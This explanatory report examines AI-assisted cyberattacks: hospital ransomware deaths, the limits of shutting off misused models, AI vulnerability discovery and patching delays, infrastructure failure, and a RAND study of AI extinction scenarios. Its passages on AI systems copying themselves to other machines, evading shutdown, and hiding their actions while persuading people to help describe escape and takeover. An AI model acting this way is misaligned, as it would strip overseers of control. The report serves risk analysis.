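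The clearest case began in London on June 3, 2024, when criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, a company that tests blood and other samples for hospitals. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust announced that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

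Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* reports that the trust's investigation found the attack was one of several factors that contributed to the death. That is normal in medicine, where a late test result harms a patient who is already ill. Counting only deaths in which the attack was the sole cause would exclude almost every death from interrupted care.

Data theft can lead to a death without interrupting treatment or damaging equipment. In Finland, a hacker stole therapy notes from the psychotherapy company Vastaamo and blackmailed its patients, which contributed to one patient's suicide, according to Straw and colleagues.

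### Patients who survive with injuries

Injuries are probably more common than deaths, but hospitals measure them even less consistently. The Independent reports that health officials confirmed the Synnovis attack harmed 170 patients. A study in the review by Straw and colleagues found that 3.1% of hip fracture patients developed pressure ulcers in hospital after a cyberattack, compared with 2.1% before it. These painful wounds can form when a patient lies in one position for too long. The attack could plausibly have caused the increase, since it gave nurses more work, but other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

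Cyberattacks can also harm cancer patients by interrupting radiotherapy, which is given as a planned series of doses. If the series stops, a tumour can start growing again. The review describes five patients in Ireland whose treatment was interrupted by a 2021 cyberattack. It also describes doctors having to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory, which could lead to a dangerous mistake. The harm from an interrupted treatment or a wrong dose may not appear until long after the computers are working again.

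### Deaths and AI-run attacks

The sceptics are right that cyberattacks have not caused mass casualties. Even the American estimate comes to only about one Medicare death per attack. But hackers can kill people without controlling machinery such as ventilators or drug pumps. The criminals who attacked Synnovis, a laboratory company, delayed a blood test just by making its files unreadable.

Nobody has publicly tied a death to an attack run by AI. The attacks in the American study, and those in Düsseldorf, Alabama and London, all happened before Anthropic's 2025 report of the first espionage campaign run mostly by AI. Straw and colleagues, who searched for studies published up to July 2026, mention no AI-run attack in their review.

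It may be too early to expect such evidence. King's College Hospital took a year to announce one death, and the American study appeared about four years after the last attacks it covers. If an AI agent locked a hospital's records this autumn and a patient died as a result, researchers might not find out for several years. They would also have to learn that AI ran the attack, which the patient's medical records wouldn't show.

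If AI doubled the number of attacks on American hospitals, and each attack did as much harm as those between 2016 and 2021, estimated deaths among Medicare patients would rise from about one a month to about two.

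## Can the damage be contained?

An AI company can stop an attack that runs on its own service, but nobody can switch off a model that attackers have downloaded. Defenders now use AI to find far more software flaws than before, but a system stays vulnerable until someone installs the fix, which often takes months. When an attack gets through, most machines stop without hurting anyone, and people can restart them. The worst realistic result of hacking alone is probably a long power cut across a large region, which could kill hundreds or thousands of people.

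### When the off switch works

The switch works best when one company runs the model and knows which accounts the attackers use. The company can refuse requests from those accounts, and the agent then can't plan its next step. AISI, which owned its test system, stopped its July test within about an hour.

An outside company is usually slower. Anthropic took about ten days to identify and ban the accounts in the 2025 espionage campaign, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over Zero Energy in about 15 hours. Someone also has to decide to use the switch. OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to a test in June and let the test continue.

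Switching off the model doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose the group attacking the water company loses its AI account on the second day. It still has the administrator's password, and its malware is still on the clerk's computer. The group can carry on by hand or connect its software to another model.

No company can cut off access to a model that has already been downloaded. Removing the attackers' software from the internet doesn't help much either, since most of the ARTEX control pages that researchers counted in November had appeared after the developer took ARTEX down. Open-weight models are still somewhat weaker than the best commercial ones. Analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's think high computing costs and restricted access to the best models limit large autonomous campaigns for now, but they expect those barriers to be temporary (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws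 Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). In a statement quoted by the security news site Security Affairs, Anthropic said it expected many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and that no company yet had strong enough safeguards against misuse.

Attackers who steal computing power are easier to stop, because the owner of the machines can turn them off after noticing the theft. A large model keeps expensive chips busy, so the owner may notice a high bill or a slow server. But if an attacker spreads the work over many victims' machines, the attack continues until the attacker has lost all of them.

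Malware that has already spread may have no off switch. A researcher stopped WannaCry within a day because the program happened to check a particular web address before it ran. The Toronto worm carries its own model from machine to machine, so its creator could lose control of it too.

AI systems have copied models to other computers and started them there, but only in laboratory tests on machines with known weaknesses. No AI system is publicly known to have kept itself running for long on strangers' computers while people tried to remove it. A company can therefore still shut down most agents that escape from its own tests, but shutdown works much less well in a directed attack, where the attacker wants the agent to keep running.

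The water company can also disconnect the pumps from its office network. That blocks an attack through that network whichever model the group uses, but staff may have to run the pumps by hand.

### More flaws found than fixed

Defenders have had some impressive results with AI. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and prepared fixes, and by early November OpenAI had sent several hundred of these fixes to Linux developers for review (*L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux*, Claessens, 2026).

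Large software makers are also fixing more vulnerabilities. Oracle fixed 1,449 in July 2026, up from 309 a year earlier (Olivier, 2026, *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*). Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes.

Open-source projects have had more trouble keeping up, because many depend on a few volunteers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find and fix flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, analysed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that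 Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 in about two months.

Anthropic (2026) gives a higher total of 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws, counting every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that neither total includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products, so both understate what the project has achieved. Even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known fix.

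Some of those reports don't describe real flaws. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they checked, but Anthropic sent more than 3,000 others directly to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Another six described real but minor flaws.

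A person therefore has to check whether each report is right. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October but had been able to review only about 6,000. AI has made flaws easier to find, but people still have to confirm them, fix them and release a new version of the software, which users then have to install.

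Keeping a report private also doesn't prevent others from finding the same flaw. Garrity warned that this becomes more likely the longer a finding waits. More than 1,600 entries in the ledger have turned out to be duplicates. If another researcher can find a flaw independently, a criminal with a good model can too.

### The race to install fixes

Attackers exploit few of the security flaws that are known. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the world's vulnerability catalogues had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck thinks researchers found most of them with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that attackers have exploited only about 1.4%.

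Sceptics can fairly cite that figure against anyone who treats every new flaw as an emergency. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a similar judgement from VulnCheck in July, that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. But the share has stayed about the same while the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to 1,363. Some of the newest flaws may still be exploited. A single flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use can also be enough to cause a disaster.

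Attackers are getting faster, though the estimates vary a lot with what researchers measure.

| What researchers measured | Time |
|---|---|
| Publication of a flaw to its exploitation, 2025 (median) | 120 days |
| Publication of a flaw to its exploitation, first half of 2026 (median) | 80 days |
| Disclosure to exploitation, severe flaws, third quarter of 2026 (average) | 3 days |
| Disclosure to installed fix, flaws known to be exploited (median) | 87 days |

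The first two figures come from VulnCheck and cover exploited flaws in general. The three-day figure comes from the security company Rapid7 and covers flaws rated high or critical (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rapid7 tracked 43 such flaws that attackers had newly exploited that quarter. An attacker could use 34 of them without a password or tricking anyone into clicking.

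The last figure, from Moody's, means that about half of the affected systems were still exposed after three months, even though attackers were known to be using the flaw. For flaws with no known exploitation, the median was 107 days, so evidence of real attacks sped up repairs by less than three weeks. The data date from February 2026 and cover the previous two years. Organisations may have become quicker since, but for severe flaws they would need to be much quicker to catch up.

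Google's analysts found that attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities between January and August, more than the 127 they counted for all of 2025. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they attribute the rise to attackers quickly exploiting flaws with published fixes, not to a surge in zero-days. VulnCheck's total is almost ten times as high, evidently because it counts exploited flaws differently, but both counts rose.

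Defenders of medical software had particularly little warning in November. About 100,000 healthcare providers use OpenEMR, a free program for keeping patients' records. On November 8, VulnCheck published a batch of vulnerabilities in OpenEMR and set up decoy copies of the program to see who would attack. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. They stole database passwords from the decoys and installed malware that would let them return. Baines gives no evidence that AI was involved or that any patient was harmed. But a clinic that updates its software once a month would have been exposed for weeks, and cyberattacks have most often killed people by interrupting medical care.

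Governments have responded by shortening the deadlines for fixing security flaws. CISA now requires US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check whether intruders have already used them. Each deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. An FBI official says organisations can no longer install fixes just once a quarter (CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). Another, Jason Bilnoski, says basic precautions such as a second proof of identity would still prevent the attacks the FBI investigates, including those that use AI.

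The argument that defenders gain as much as attackers is strongest for a company that can repair and update its own software. A small hospital doesn't benefit from a fix until it installs it.

### Why industrial equipment waits

The water company can't patch its PLC the way it would patch an office computer. Installing a fix may mean restarting the device, which could stop the pump. A small change in how quickly the PLC responds could also disrupt the equipment it controls, so engineers need to test the new version first, ideally on a spare. The maker may have to approve it, and a technician may have to drive to the site. In case anything goes wrong, the technician needs a copy of the old program and enough water in the tank to last through the repair.

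These delays are sensible, because a bad update can do the same damage as an attack. But they add up to weeks or months, and products their makers no longer support may never get a fix. AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities could then leave owners worse off, because they would learn of a flaw at the same time as attackers and be unable to repair it.

Owners can often protect the device without repairing it by taking it off the internet, restricting which computers may send it commands, or turning a physical key that blocks changes to its program. After the October attack on French supermarkets, the number of Danfoss controllers exposed to the internet in France fell by 71%, Infosecurity Magazine reported on October 15. That was far quicker than replacing them would have been. Shops in other countries had the same warning, but hackers still reached some of them two weeks later.

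### NotPetya and shared software

When defences fail, the damage depends heavily on how many organisations rely on the same software. The clearest example is NotPetya, malware that Russia released in June 2017. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many businesses used to file their taxes. They sent NotPetya to those businesses through the program's update system, so the victims received it from a supplier they trusted.

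Inside a company, NotPetya spread by exploiting a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, and by collecting passwords from each infected computer to log in to others. One computer without the fix could therefore expose many that had it. NotPetya demanded a ransom, but the attackers had no way to restore the files of victims who paid.

The NotPetya malware reached multinational companies through their offices in Ukraine and spread from there around the world. The victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, which claimed $1.4 billion in losses.

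Most victims recovered because the malware had wiped their computers but left the hardware intact. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while staff handled about 80% of the usual cargo by hand. Maersk was also lucky that one copy of the directory controlling access to its network survived. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, that copy was on a server in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the malware arrived. Merck borrowed vaccine doses from a US government stockpile while its factories recovered.

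Nobody has confirmed a death from NotPetya. It did disrupt hospitals in Pennsylvania, and the studies of ransomware suggest that officials could easily have missed a few deaths there.

NotPetya spread widely without any AI. AI could help a less skilled group break into a supplier like the one behind M.E.Doc, the step that took the most skill. An agent could also adapt the attack to each victim, as the Toronto worm does, though this would probably slow its spread. Recovery would be much harder if the malware ruined devices as well as wiping them. Maersk could reinstall a PC within hours, but a water company with a ruined PLC needs a replacement and somebody who can program it.

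### Fail-safe design, manual operation and spare parts

Engineers expect machines to lose power and computers to crash, so they design many machines to stop safely when that happens. On a train, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so if a hose breaks, the pressure falls and the train stops. A spring can close a fuel valve when the signal holding it open disappears. A boiler's relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the computer is doing.

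These designs work well against an attacker who shuts systems down. They are less reliable against one who sends valid but harmful commands, because the machine hasn't failed and nothing triggers the spring. A relief valve still helps in that case because it responds to the pressure itself. A shutdown can also be dangerous when people need the machine to keep running. Although a train is safe once it stops, stopping a ventilator endangers the patient, and a heating system that shuts down safely can leave people freezing.

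Manual operation covers some of this gap. Ukraine's engineers restored power by hand within hours in both 2015 and 2016. But manual operation requires equipment with manual controls and staff who know how to use them, and a company that has automated its pumps and cut its staff may no longer have such staff.

Containment also depends on how many sites fail at once. Suppose a region has 20 repair crews, each able to restart three pumping stations a day, and each station serves one town with a day's water in its tower. If 30 stations fail, the crews finish in half a day and no town runs out of water. If 600 fail, the work takes ten days, and about 540 towns run out before a crew arrives. That would be a regional emergency, even though the individual attacks were no more sophisticated than in the first case.

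Spare parts set a similar limit, because a utility may keep a few spare PLCs but not enough to replace all of them. The largest power transformers are even harder to replace. Manufacturers build them to order, which often takes more than a year, and moving one can require special vehicles. If an attacker only opens circuit breakers, engineers can end the blackout by closing them, but destroying many large transformers could leave an area short of electricity for months.

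### What a long regional power cut would do

Short blackouts rarely kill many people. In April 2025, a fault cut power to most of Spain and Portugal, and nearly everyone had it back by the next morning. Fewer than a dozen deaths were reported.

A power cut becomes more dangerous as backups run out. Mobile phone masts often have only a few hours of battery power. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel deliveries, and petrol stations need electricity to pump fuel. Water towers empty if the pumps that fill them have no power. Food and some medicines spoil. People who depend on oxygen machines or dialysis at home need somewhere else to go. In cold weather, people without heating may freeze, or poison themselves with fumes by using a generator or grill indoors.

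Two natural disasters suggest how many people could die in a long power cut. A winter storm in February 2021 cut power to about 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, some of them for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, mostly from the cold. In Puerto Rico, some residents waited almost a year for power after Hurricane Maria in 2017, and researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths in the first six months. The hurricane also destroyed homes and blocked roads, so a cyberattack that caused an equally long power cut in good weather would probably kill fewer people. The number could be higher if the attack affected a larger population.

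That would be a mass-casualty event, the highest of the five grades of harm, but well short of what Dubber and Lazar call a catastrophe. The 2004 tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, is near the bottom of their range.

No hacker has come close to causing such a power cut. Attackers would have to destroy equipment at many substations before engineers disconnected them, and each substation may have different protective devices. The 2016 attack near Kyiv may have been meant to destroy equipment at one substation, but it apparently failed to do so. AI could reduce the labour of studying many sites, but researchers have not shown that it can defeat the sites' protective devices. A country at war could make the outage longer by also bombing substations or attacking repair crews.

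### The RAND study and human extinction

A regional disaster would fall far short of human extinction. RAND studied whether AI could cause extinction by any means, including hacking. Vermeer, who led the work, describes a team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They set aside whether AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for scenarios that would disprove it.

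The first of the three routes they examined was nuclear war, which they think would probably leave survivors even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, and the warheads could not irradiate all of the world's farmland or throw up as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team considered engineered diseases a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. A combination of diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

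The third route was climate change. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. People could survive ordinary warming by moving, as far as the poles if necessary, but a few hundred million tonnes of these gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic people make in a year. AI would have to arrange production of the gases without international monitors stopping it.

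Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to cause but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI system would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The team thinks the attempt would fail if any one were missing. Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could build an AI system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

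Hacking would mainly help an attacker control physical systems, and even then only partly. An intruder in a chemical plant can misuse what the plant already has, but making hundreds of millions of tonnes of a banned gas would take many factories, raw materials and workers who didn't question what they were making. Hacking a laboratory would not supply a disease that nobody had designed. On this evidence, hacking alone is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction.

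One objection is that an AI system might take control of society first and kill people only later, a scenario described in *Stuxnet, not Skynet*. Vermeer's conditions allow for this, because they include the AI system persuading people to help it and being able to survive without them. But hacking would be a small part of such a plan.

The study is also no reason to worry less about smaller disasters. Vermeer's team deliberately set aside global catastrophe and societal collapse to study only human extinction. An attack that killed 3,000 people in a winter blackout would not have counted. Vermeer supports AI safety research partly because the same precautions would reduce harms less severe than extinction but more certain to happen.
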